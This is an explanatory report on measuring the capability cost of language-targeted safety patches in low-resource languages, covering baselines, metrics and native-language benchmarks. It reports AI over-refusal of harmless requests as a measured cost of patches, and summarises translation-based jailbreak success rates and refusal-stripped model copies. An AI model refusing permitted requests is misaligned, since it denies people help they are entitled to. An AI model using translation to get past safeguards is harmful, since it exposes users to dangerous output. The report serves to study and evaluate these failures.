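# Measuring the Capability Cost of Safety Interventions in the Languages They Target

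## What a safety patch can cost the speakers of a language

Large language models learn from text that is mostly in English and a few other languages, and developers then train them further to answer questions and refuse dangerous ones. A safety intervention, or patch, is a change to a trained model meant to reduce harmful output. Many patches target a particular language. For example, a model may already refuse to explain bomb-making in English, and its developers want it to refuse in Hausa, Latvian or Thai as well. A patch that achieves this can still make the model worse in the target language. Its Hausa may start to read like a bad translation, it may get facts wrong that it used to get right, or it may refuse harmless requests. A patch's capability cost in a language is the fluency, accuracy or helpfulness that the model loses in that language because of the patch.

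A safety patch that makes a model less capable in a low-resource language can affect a great many people. A language is low-resource if it has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. Hausa is low-resource despite having more than 200 million speakers, according to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues.

### Why developers patch particular languages

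Safety training in English protects speakers of other languages unevenly. Researchers usually show this with an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer from a model. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts into low-resource languages and got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% in high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that the pattern has recurred since. One of those studies found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

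The gap persists in models released after GPT-4. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, sent harmful requests in 12 European languages to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English and about 34% of those in Latvian and Slovenian. They also took a larger Llama model whose refusal behaviour others had removed, and used only English examples to retrain it to refuse. It still gave harmful answers to about 20% of the Slovenian requests. Training on all 12 languages reduced that to 1.5%.

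Adding a few more languages to the training data does not reliably protect the rest. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3-8B on safe answers in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it on the benchmark MultiJail, a fixed set of harmful prompts with a fixed scoring method. Attack success fell from 22% to 9% in Bengali. In two languages missing from the training data, it stayed near 95% (Swahili) and rose from 20% to 36% (Javanese). A developer who wants the model to be safe in Swahili will probably have to target Swahili directly.

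Studies like these sort languages into resource tiers by how much text exists in each language, but the tiers differ from study to study. Qin and colleagues call Vietnamese high-resource, Thai medium and Swahili low. Krasnodębska and colleagues put Polish and Czech in their low-resource tier, though both have far more text on the web than Swahili does. A result for "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages the study included in that tier.

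Why English safety fails to carry over is in dispute. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. They averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. Call the result e, the English "refusal direction". The same subtraction for Hausa prompts gives h. The share of the English signal that survives in Hausa is then

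(h · e) / (e · e) × 100%

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. At 100%, a harmful Hausa prompt would push the model towards refusal as far as an English one does. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili the figure stayed below 10% for nearly every pair of language and model, and Hausa hovered around zero. Swahili in Llama, at 27%, was the exception. Oppong and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts in these languages mostly fail to reach the region that triggers refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) has the rival explanation in its title: the model registers the harm and does not act on it. The disagreement has practical weight, because a light adjustment to the refusal step can only help where the model recognises the harm to begin with.

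Developers could translate every prompt into English instead of patching the model for the language, but *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) objects that translation can alter or lose the intent that a safety check has to catch.

### How a patch works, and how it can do damage

The simplest patch is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which the model imitates example answers. For a safety patch, many of the examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model learns the faults in those answers too, so their source matters. Good answers in a low-resource language are expensive and hard to produce, as Qin and colleagues point out, and developers often machine-translate English ones instead.

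Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, tested how training on machine-translated answers affects a model's Norwegian. They trained two versions of the same Norwegian base model. One learned to imitate machine-translated answers. The other wrote its own answers, which a second model graded, and never saw a translated one. Five native speakers then compared pairs of texts and picked the more fluent one in each. They preferred the version trained without translated answers in 67.5% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The training data covered general requests, not refusals, so the experiment supports the idea that translated training data makes a model less fluent, but it doesn't measure how large the effect would be for a safety patch.

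Training on a narrow set of refusals brings a different risk: the model may repeat the same few phrases everywhere. Krasnodębska and colleagues found an extreme case of stock refusal in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It was the safest model they tested, with attack success never above 2%, and it almost always refused in the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request. Training only on refusals also doesn't teach the model to distinguish dangerous requests from those that merely sound dangerous, which can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports that the same instruction tuning that lowered attack success raised over-refusal. Its remedy is to add harmless prompts to the training and favour helpful answers over refusals on them.

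That remedy uses the second common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. In a safety patch the preferred answer, w, is typically a refusal and the rejected one, l, a harmful reply. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The constant β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap inside the square brackets counts. If training makes the refusal ten times less likely and the harmful reply a hundred times less likely, the gap widens and the model improves by this measure, even though it is now less likely to produce the well-written refusal from the data. The formula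 does not reward good prose for its own sake, so, as Lemofouet and colleagues remark in their Hausa study, DPO gives a model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

A third family of patches uses no example answers and instead changes the model's internal activations, the hidden states that Oppong and colleagues examined. In activation steering, the developer computes a refusal direction, usually from English prompts, and adds some multiple of it to the activations while the model reads or writes. A related method makes the change permanent by editing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Both methods take little compute and need no text in the target language. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) applies steering to Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba and reports that scores on MMLU, a broad English exam of school and professional knowledge, fell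 by less than 0.35 percentage points. That result is reassuring about general reasoning but is little evidence of how well the model still writes Igala, since a model can keep its exam score while its Igala sentences become incoherent.

Steering also varies in strength, and steering strong enough to stop harmful answers may stop harmless ones too. Even well-tuned steering controls when a model refuses but does not guarantee how it words the refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports this limit for its own method. Qin and colleagues add that such methods tend to work on one set of prompts and weaken on another.

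### Fluency, accuracy and helpfulness

Samuel and colleagues define fluent text as natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it, and they treat fluency as independent of truth. In an invented example, a woman in Riga asks a model for a polite letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. Before the patch, the letter reads like any Latvian letter. After the patch, the content is the same but the letter is less fluent, because two case endings are wrong and the closing formula is translated word for word from English.

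Accuracy is whether the answer is right. For example, a pupil in Thailand asks which river runs through Bangkok. Before the patch, the model correctly said the Chao Phraya, but the patched model replies, in perfect Thai, that it is the Mekong.

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the person who asked. A shopkeeper in Kano asks in Hausa how to kill the rats in his storeroom. The original model explained traps, sealed containers and how to keep poison away from food. The patched model might refuse because the request contains the word "kill", or it might advise him in two correct, well-formed sentences to keep the room clean and call a professional. Counting refusals would not detect the second failure. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found that answers lost useful detail in this way across several languages. Their measure, Safety Cost, captures these losses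 as well as outright refusals.

These losses can occur separately, so no single score measures all of them. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained the smaller of their stripped Llama models on English refusals and tested it on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam. Its scores barely changed, going from 53.4% to 53.8% in German and from 49.9% to 49.8% in Czech. But its language consistency, the share of answers given in the language of the question, dropped by nearly 40% in both languages. The exam was unlikely to reveal this drop because it is multiple-choice, so a model can pass it without writing any German or Czech.

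The same researchers had a language model grade short texts written by the models for fluency and linguistic correctness. For the small model, both scores fell, and they fell further in the low-resource group. For the large model, fluency mostly improved while correctness declined. The evidence is thin, with one judge and 50 prompts per language, so small differences between languages should not carry much weight, but the contrast with the flat exam scores is harder to dismiss.

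### From "alignment tax" to the cost for one language

Researchers worried about this trade-off long before they looked at individual languages. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) asked whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless imposes a "tax" on its performance. They used a mild intervention, a long prompt containing 14 model conversations, without retraining. The prompt made small models worse at Python programming tests but made the two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. They concluded that large models lose little performance, and warned that heavier interventions might do more harm.

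In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on example answers and then on human preferences. Its scores fell on public tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and reduced it greatly by also training the model on the kind of text it had first learned from. Over 96% of their training data was English, and the tests could not have shown how the procedure affected the model's Swahili.

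Later papers applied the phrase to other languages and used it to mean different things. *CONGRAD* (2025) measures accuracy on Global MMLU in ten languages after multilingual preference training, and finds a slight gain instead of a loss. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, define a "linguistic alignment tax" as the drop in a model's ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They measured it in 101 languages and found that low-resource languages lose the most. They compared models before and after all later training, of which safety training is only a part, so their figures don't show how much of the drop a safety patch would cause. In the Hausa study, the tax is a trade-off between safety, fluency and helpfulness within one language. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a tax exists just because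 they tested different abilities.

### The order of the work

To measure what a patch did to a model's Hausa, evaluators first have to choose a comparison. The model's Hausa was probably weaker than its English before the patch, so comparing the patched model's Hausa with its English would wrongly attribute that existing gap to the patch. Evaluators then need at least one test for each kind of loss, with questions that suit the language. For answers that can't be marked with an answer key, they have to choose between native speakers and a machine judge, which affects both the cost and how far the judgments can be trusted. Finally, they have to decide whether a measured drop is more than chance and whether it is small enough to accept. Developers should set the largest acceptable drop before they see the scores, since a team that has already built the patch can find almost any drop tolerable.

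## Choosing what to compare the patched model with

A patched model that writes poor Hausa may have written poor Hausa before the patch. Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,000 Hausa safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. On 200 harmless Hausa prompts, its helpfulness score was 0.256 before this training and 0.235 afterwards, where 1 would mean that every answer was fully helpful. The original model also refused all 500 harmful prompts in the test, but a machine judge rated the language of 96% of those refusals as low quality. Often the model had failed to engage with the Hausa prompt.

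Poor performance before the patch can also hide harm. A model that barely answers in Hausa can't get much worse at it, so a small drop there is weak evidence that the patch does little damage.

The measured effect of a patch depends on which earlier model the evaluator compares it with. Lemofouet and colleagues rated the language of the refusals on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.021, the model after SFT 0.350, and the model after DPO 0.036. The finished patch therefore improved the Hausa very slightly over the original model, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to ship the patch. A developer deciding whether to keep the DPO step needs the comparison with the SFT model, which shows that DPO removed nearly all of the gain from SFT.

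### What each baseline isolates

The obvious baseline is the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from just before the patch. Evaluators give both versions the same prompts under the same settings, and the difference in their results is the patch's total effect in that language. Every evaluation should report this difference because users will experience it, but it doesn't show which part of the patch caused it.

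For example, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model to be safer in six languages. Harmful answers fell by 55%, and its answers to general questions had a 71% win rate against those of the checkpoint it started from. Only 15% of the training examples concerned safety, and the rest were general examples of good answers, so the win rate doesn't show whether the safety examples themselves made the model more or less helpful. The trained versions did worse than the starting checkpoint on translation. The researchers attribute this to the lack of translation examples in the training data, which is plausible, but a comparison with the starting checkpoint can't test that explanation.

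A second baseline can isolate the effect of the safety data. The developer takes another copy of the same checkpoint, gives it the same amount of training on harmless examples, and compares it with the patched model. If the refusals are machine-translated Hausa, the harmless answers should be too, or damage from bad translation will look like an effect of the safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues trained a version without safety data as a reference point for harmfulness, but it drew on 60,000 examples, compared with about 35,000 in the 15% mix. A difference between the two could therefore come from the amount of training as well as the kind.

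A patch that changes only selected parts of a model should also be compared with one that changes randomly chosen parts. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains only the parts that its method links to safety across languages, and separately trains a random set of the same size. If both gave the same result, the selection method would have made no difference.

Outsiders can rarely use the first two baselines, because companies seldom publish the checkpoints from before their safety training. But for many open models, other people have published copies with the refusals removed. An evaluator can compare the released model with such a copy to estimate how much its safety training as a whole reduced its capabilities. The copy is made from the safety-trained model, so it may differ from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the refusals may damage other abilities, and it may leave some of the safety training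 in place.

When a study starts from a stripped copy of a model, its results also depend on whether the retrained model is compared with that copy or with the publicly released model. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained a stripped Llama model on refusals in 12 languages. In Polish, retraining cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully from 79% to 5.8%, but the figure for the publicly released Llama model was 2.3%. The retrained model is therefore much safer than the stripped copy but slightly less safe than the released model. Capability scores can mislead in the same way.

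### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests three models for accuracy in Hausa and English: the original checkpoint, a patched version, and a copy of the checkpoint given harmless training instead of the patch. The numbers are invented.

| Language | Before | After harmless training | After the patch | Loss due to safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 45 | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| English | 80 | 80 | 79 | 1 |

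Hausa lost 5 points with the patch. Harmless training alone cost 2 of them, so the safety data account for the other 3. In English the twin lost nothing, and the safety data account for 1 point. The extra cost in Hausa is

(43 − 40) − (80 − 79) = 2 points

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. The first subtraction removes the effect that any further training would have had on the language, and the second removes the effect that the safety data had on both languages alike. Without the twin, the developer would have compared a 5-point loss with a 1-point loss and reported an extra loss of 4 points, twice the correct figure.

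The 2-point difference measures how much more Hausa speakers lose than English speakers, but a report that gives only this last subtraction would hide the 5 points that a Hausa speaker loses. A point may also matter more in one language than in the other. If the test offers four options per question, guessing scores 25, so the model started only 20 points above guessing in Hausa and 55 above it in English. Losing 3 points in Hausa therefore removes 15% of the model's margin over guessing, while losing 1 point in English removes about 2%.

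Chance can produce differences of this size too. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which developers fix with a number called a seed. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, repeated the same fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The average scores across its tests were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. One patched model and one twin could easily differ by 2 points because of the seed alone, so a developer who has the compute should train each version with several seeds.

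### Harmless training changes models too

The twin is worth the computing power because even harmless training can noticeably change a model. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 everyday questions and answers with the help of a language model, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages, including Spanish and Irish. They then trained six small open models on one language at a time, with three seeds each, and tested every version on 440 harmful requests in both English and the language of training.

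The results varied by model. Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, initially complied with 30% of the harmful English requests, but this rose to 66% after harmless training in English and 77% after harmless training in Hindi. Compliance by Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B fell from 83% to 37% after training in Hindi. Qwen also began to answer fewer ordinary requests, so the drop doesn't show that it became safer. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that its general abilities were breaking down.

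Llama-3.2-1B is the clearest example of how leaving out the twin can lead to a wrong conclusion. After training on harmless everyday questions and answers in Hindi, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 35% to 51% in English and fell from 23% to 14% in Hindi. A developer who had trained the model on Hindi refusals and seen the same fall in Hindi would naturally credit the refusals, even though harmless training had the same effect.

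Training on harmless data also affected how well the models handled the language. Hawkins and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training in Irish lowered the perplexity of Irish text for the Gemma and Qwen models and raised it for the Llama models. Native speakers found 17% of a sample of the translations used for Irish training inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages. Patching a Llama model with Irish refusals of similar quality might make its Irish worse, but so might training it on harmless examples of that quality.

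The models were small, with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the main experiments used fairly aggressive training settings. The shifts persisted under gentler settings, and a smaller trial on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters found a similar pattern. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test a safety patch, so their figures can't be subtracted from anyone else's result. The direction of the shift depended on the model and the language, so there is no standard correction, and developers have to train a twin of their own model.

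### Measuring Safety Cost with stripped copies

Yoon and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to compare how much capability models lose to safety training in different languages. They worked with released models, which have no counterpart trained the same way without the safety training, so they compared each model with a copy that had its safety training removed. A model from before any instruction training would have been a poor substitute because it can't hold a coherent conversation.

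They define the Safety Cost in a language L as the probability that a judge finds the answer of the unaligned model (the stripped copy) more helpful than the answer of the aligned one (the released model):

Cost(L) = P(unaligned preferred to aligned, in L)

The Marginal Safety Cost is the difference from English:

MSC(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

A positive value means that safety training reduces the model's capability more for speakers of L than for English speakers. This is again a difference-in-differences. Comparing with the stripped copy removes the model's general weakness in L, and comparing with English removes the loss that speakers of both languages share.

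The study covers four large open models and six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Most ordinary questions never set off a safeguard, so Yoon and colleagues took 300 prompts from three over-refusal test sets, which collect harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English. GPT-5-mini compared the two answers to each prompt in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position.

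| Model | Cost in English (%) | Average extra cost in the other five languages | The same, for answers of similar length | The same, on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | −5.9 | not given |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety interventions consistently reduce capability more for non-English users. Their figures support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, which lose more capability in all five other languages than in English. In Llama-3.3, the difference from English ranges from −6.0 in Chinese to +4.6 in Arabic and averages almost zero. Qwen3 loses the most capability in English. In a second set of Qwen3 figures, apparently from the model's reasoning mode, the average gap shrinks to about one point.

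Sample size also matters. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calculates that with 500 prompts and one judge, a comparison of win rates can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Yoon and colleagues used 300 prompts per language. Their setup differs, so the threshold is only a rough guide. By that standard, the Gemma-3 gap is clear, the Qwen2.5 gap is borderline, and the Llama-3.3 differences can't be distinguished from zero.

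The last two columns of the table show checks on other explanations for the gap. Judges often favour longer answers, and comparing only answers of similar length removed about 30% of the gap in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. For the final column, Yoon and colleagues ran the comparison on 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger the safeguards. The Qwen2.5 gap vanished, which links it to safety training. About a third of the Gemma-3 gap remained and probably has another source.

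### What a cost of 50% means

A cost of 50% means that safety training did no net harm, although the definition suggests that this would be 0%. Yoon and colleagues use a scoring scheme from *Chatbot Arena* (2024), in which a win scores 10, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a verdict of "significantly better" counts as three wins. If the aligned and unaligned models gave identical answers to every prompt, the judge would call every comparison a tie and the cost would be 50%. A cost below 50% means that the judge on balance preferred the aligned model.

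Gemma-3 has the largest gap between languages, but its average capability cost outside English is about 37%, so the judge still preferred the safety-trained model more often than not. The gap shows that safety training helps Gemma-3's answers less, or harms them more, outside English. It doesn't show that the stripped copy would serve Korean speakers better.

Using the stripped copies as the baseline probably makes all these measured capability losses look smaller than they are. On a broad multilingual exam, the stripped Gemma-3 averaged 62.2 against 66.0 for the original, and the stripped Qwen3 dropped almost as much. An aligned model can therefore outscore its stripped copy just because stripping damaged the copy. Stripping damaged Gemma-3 more in each of the other five languages than in English. That should have made the measured losses outside English look smaller, so it can't explain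 why they were larger.

The Llama-3.3 copy has the opposite problem, because much of its safety training seems to remain. It gave harmful answers to only 30% of the harmful English requests in MultiJail, compared with 84% for the stripped Gemma-3. We can therefore learn little from its small differences between languages about how much that training reduces capability.

### The double penalty, and costs that are low for a bad reason

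Yoon and colleagues compare each language's capability loss with its Safety Gain, which is how much alignment reduces the share of harmful answers. A language suffers a "double penalty" if it loses more capability than English and gains less safety. They report that most non-English languages are in this position, but in their published figures only 9 of the 20 pairings of language and model qualify, none of them in Qwen3. The shortfall in safety is also often small. In Gemma-3, the four languages with a double penalty gain only one to two points less than English, out of about 78. In Llama-3.3, the shortfall is clearer for Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, at 4 to 6 points out of 23, but their extra capability losses are small.

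A low capability cost can also mean that a safeguard isn't working. Suppose a safeguard works in English but never activates in Korean. The aligned model then answers Korean requests just as the unaligned one does, so it shows no capability cost in Korean, but Korean speakers get no protection. Evaluators should therefore never report a capability cost without the safety gain beside it.

Yoon and colleagues explain the small capability losses in Qwen3 this way, and the Korean results give some support. The aligned Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 6.7% in English. But the rate was also 6.7% in Thai, and only 3.5% in Chinese, so the safeguard clearly engages in those two languages, at least on openly harmful requests. Something else must keep the losses small there.

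### The check with matched checkpoints

To find out whether the stripped copies had distorted the results, Yoon and colleagues also built a pair of models from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no safety training. They trained both on the same 60,000 instructions, balanced over the six languages. They then trained one on 20,000 more harmless instructions of the same kind and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The first is a harmless-training twin that never had any safety training to strip out.

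Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The average excludes Korean because the small models wrote broken Korean. With the stripped copy of Qwen3-32B, Safety Cost had been 57.4% in English and 47.9% in the same four languages.

This supports the method but contradicts the headline finding, since the loss was largest for English speakers. Yoon and colleagues answer that the check was never meant to reproduce that finding. They had the resources to train only one family of models, Qwen3, which is the family whose safeguards they think engage too little outside English. They put more weight on the fact that two independent methods found the same pattern in that family. If stripping a model introduced its own errors, there would be no reason to expect the two methods to agree.

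The agreement between the two methods is some evidence that stripped copies are sound, but less than it seems. The safety examples in this experiment were all in English, and such training carries over poorly to other languages, so the same training might have reduced capability mainly in English in a model from any family. The methods may therefore agree more because of the choice of training data than because stripped copies are sound. They also disagree about Chinese, which is 16 points below English in one and 2 points below in the other. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to extra Chinese safety training in the released model.

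The twin is not a perfect match either, because its additional examples were multilingual, unlike the safety examples. This difference should have helped the twin outside English and made the measured capability losses there larger, so it doesn't explain why they were small. For a developer with a Hausa patch, the larger gap in the evidence is that no model in this study was trained on safety examples in the language it was meant to protect.

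### How far to trust the judgments

Yoon and colleagues asked three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, to judge about 100 pairs of answers in their own language without seeing the machine's verdicts. Each agreed with the machine on 77% or 78% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.63 and 0.66. Most disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie. When the human and the machine both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time.

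Agreement was about as good in Korean and Chinese as in English, which matters most for a comparison between languages. Only one person checked each of these languages, so the check can't show how often two native speakers would have agreed. Nobody checked Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese. A stronger machine judge, GPT-5.2, ranked Korean, Thai and Chinese in the same order of capability cost, with slightly smaller gaps.

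The judge was instructed not to reward or penalise writing style or choice of language, as long as the content was helpful. A patch that made a model's Thai clumsy, or made it answer Thai questions in English, could therefore leave the Safety Cost unchanged.

The study also doesn't cover the languages that most need patches. Even Thai has far more text online than Hausa or Igala. The method would be harder to use for smaller languages, because measuring what safety training removed requires a model that can follow instructions in the language. It also works only for open models, since outsiders can't remove the safety training from a model whose weights are secret.

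### What an outsider can do with a closed model

Anyone with access to a closed model can still count its refusals in different languages. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, asked four closed models 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, refused 8 of the questions in Zulu, 6 in Swahili and none in English. Gemini-3-Flash refused none in any language. The counts are small, and they include only outright refusals with no useful content. *HealMed* also warns that such differences may reflect a company's policies as well as the model's behaviour. Without a baseline, the counts can't show whether GPT-4o refused more questions in Zulu because of a safety patch or because it understood them less well.

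An outsider can narrow this down with the ordinary-prompt check from Yoon and colleagues. The evaluator gives the model two sets of harmless Zulu requests, matched for difficulty, with only one set worded to sound dangerous, and then does the same in English. If the model is weak in Zulu generally, it should do worse than in English on both sets. If it does worse only on the dangerous-sounding set, safety training is the likelier cause.

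Some companies keep an older version of a model available for a while after releasing a new one. Evaluators can compare the two by running the same prompts on both and saving the answers before the old version disappears. But an update usually changes many things at once, so the comparison measures the change in capability from the whole update. Only the company can isolate the effect of the safety data, by training an otherwise identical model without it.

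## Testing accuracy with questions written in the language

The best questions for comparing a patched model's accuracy with a baseline's usually come from a natively authored test, meaning one originally written in the language. For a patch in Estonian, for example, evaluators can use the exams that Estonian pupils take.

Speakers and researchers have now produced tests written in more than a hundred languages. Many are of little use for judging a patch, because the model gets nearly every question right or nearly every question wrong. Some tests that appear to be written in the language also contain questions originally written in English.

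### Where test questions come from

Local exams are a large source of questions written in the language. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages, including school exams, medical licensing exams and driving tests. Exam boards have already written and checked these questions, so evaluators can collect many with little work. But a language that schools and ministries rarely use will have few exams.

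Speakers can also write new questions. For *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), more than 350 contributors from over 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages about everyday life. This works even for languages with hardly any digital text, such as Ekpeye, which is spoken in Nigeria.

A third approach is to have people translate an English test. They may also localize it by replacing details that make no sense locally, such as an American law. IrokoBench, a test for 17 African languages, consists of human-verified translations, according to *Global PIQA*. Human translators can make the wording sound right, but the subject matter stays foreign unless they also localize the questions.

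Machine translation is the cheapest option. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used versions of the MMLU exam that DeepL had translated into Estonian, Lithuanian, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian.

Many suites mix questions written in the language with translated ones. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026) combines questions written in Kyrgyz with four translated English tests. Even the part of *Global PIQA* meant to be native includes Hungarian and Romanian questions that one group wrote in English and then translated, as well as some Yoruba questions adapted from an English test. An evaluator therefore has to check how the questions in the target language were made rather than rely on the suite's label.

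Descriptions of the same test can also conflict. *EKA-EVAL* (Sinha, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) describes BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, as 52,000 native question-answer pairs from 16 cultures. Romanou and colleagues describe its questions as translated into multiple languages. Both could be right if researchers translated the questions and local people supplied the answers.

The word "localized" causes similar confusion. *Global PIQA* applies it to ArabicMMLU, IndoMMLU (Indonesian) and KMMLU (Korean), probably to mean that local researchers followed MMLU's format with their own material, but it makes them sound like adapted translations of MMLU. Romanou and colleagues put ArabicMMLU questions directly into a collection designed to avoid translation, which suggests that those questions were not translated.

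Regional suites also need to be checked for whether their questions were originally written in the languages they test. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan et al., 2025) classifies SEA-HELM, a suite for Southeast Asian languages, as not originally written in those languages, but classifies SeaExam and SeaBench, from the same region, as native. Sinha and colleagues' toolkit offers MILU, a knowledge test for Indian languages, alongside Indian-language versions of English tests such as HellaSwag. Averaging all its Indian-language scores would hide differences between results on MILU and results on the versions of English tests.

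### A catalogue of tests

The table covers five suites built mainly from material in the target language, two of which this report has not yet described. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) contains seven sets of Estonian tasks, four of which appear below. *FormosanBench* (Lin, Chen and Zhang, 2025) contains material in three endangered languages of Taiwan.

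| Test | Languages | Who wrote the items | Number of items | Format | Answers public? | What a score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | 44 | Exam boards and licensing bodies | 22,635 in the larger public subset, at most 550 per language | Four options | Yes | School and professional knowledge, much of it regional |
| Global PIQA, native part | 136 language varieties, including Hausa, Swahili and Thai | Native speakers, many of them researchers | 100 per variety | Two options | Yes | Everyday common sense |
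| Estonian benchmark | Estonian | Exam setters, makers of a quiz game, dictionary editors | 1,614 exam, 800 trivia, 1,400 declension and 1,000 vocabulary questions | Options for exams and trivia, short written answers for the rest | Yes | Knowledge and, separately, command of words and their forms |
| LaoBench | Lao | Linguists and subject experts | 5,000 questions, 2,000 translations and 500 open prompts, plus over 10,000 hidden questions | Four options, translation, long answers | Partly | School knowledge, knowledge of Laos, translation |
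| FormosanBench | Amis, Atayal, Paiwan | Contributors to a dictionary, textbooks and Wikipedia | 1,609 to 1,918 test sentences per language for translation, 41 to 299 articles for summaries | Written answers, speech recognition | Yes | Very little at present, because models score near zero on translation |

A suite can have many questions in total but relatively few in a given language. INCLUDE, for example, has 534 questions in Lithuanian and only 224 in Estonian.

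Thellmann and colleagues compared several more native question sets for Nordic languages. These include 3,600 quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster and 668 questions from the Danish citizenship and residence exams. For Swedish, there are 545 questions from university entrance and medical licensing exams, and another 1,292 about Swedish people and events that the model must answer in its own words. The researchers estimate that 14% of the Swedish exam questions depend on local or cultural knowledge, compared with 98% of those about Swedish people and events. Running both Swedish sets could help a developer work out whether a patch damaged the model's knowledge of Sweden or something more general.

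Romanou and colleagues tested small models on questions originally written in each language, before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. When the prompt's instructions were in the same language as the question, Gemma-7B's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 38.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's barely changed, from 54.1% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that tuning mostly on English data may have weakened performance in other languages. Some of Gemma's loss could also come from answers in the wrong format. Instruction tuning is much broader than a safety patch, but a developer can run the same comparison before and after a patch.

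### How researchers built three of the tests

For the Estonian exam questions, Lillepalu and Alumäe obtained PDFs of official exams from 2003 to 2024 from the state's education board. They converted the files to text, corrected the errors, and arranged each item by hand into a question, its options and the correct answer. One item asks whether identical twins are of the same sex, of different sexes, or can be either. For the trivia questions, they scanned 400 cards from an Estonian board game. Most of these questions are specific to Estonia, such as one asking which island usually hosts the Nargen Opera's concerts (Naissaar).

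Other tasks make the model write Estonian. In the declension task, it receives an adjective and a noun and has to put both into one of the language's 14 cases. For example, the singular genitive of *kollane päevalill* ("yellow sunflower") is *kollase päevalille*. A program that generates Estonian word forms supplied the correct answers, so a computer can mark the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average in these 2025 tests, with 89.7% on the exams, 88.9% on the trivia and 95.5% on declension. Newer models have since replaced it, so today's best scores are probably higher.

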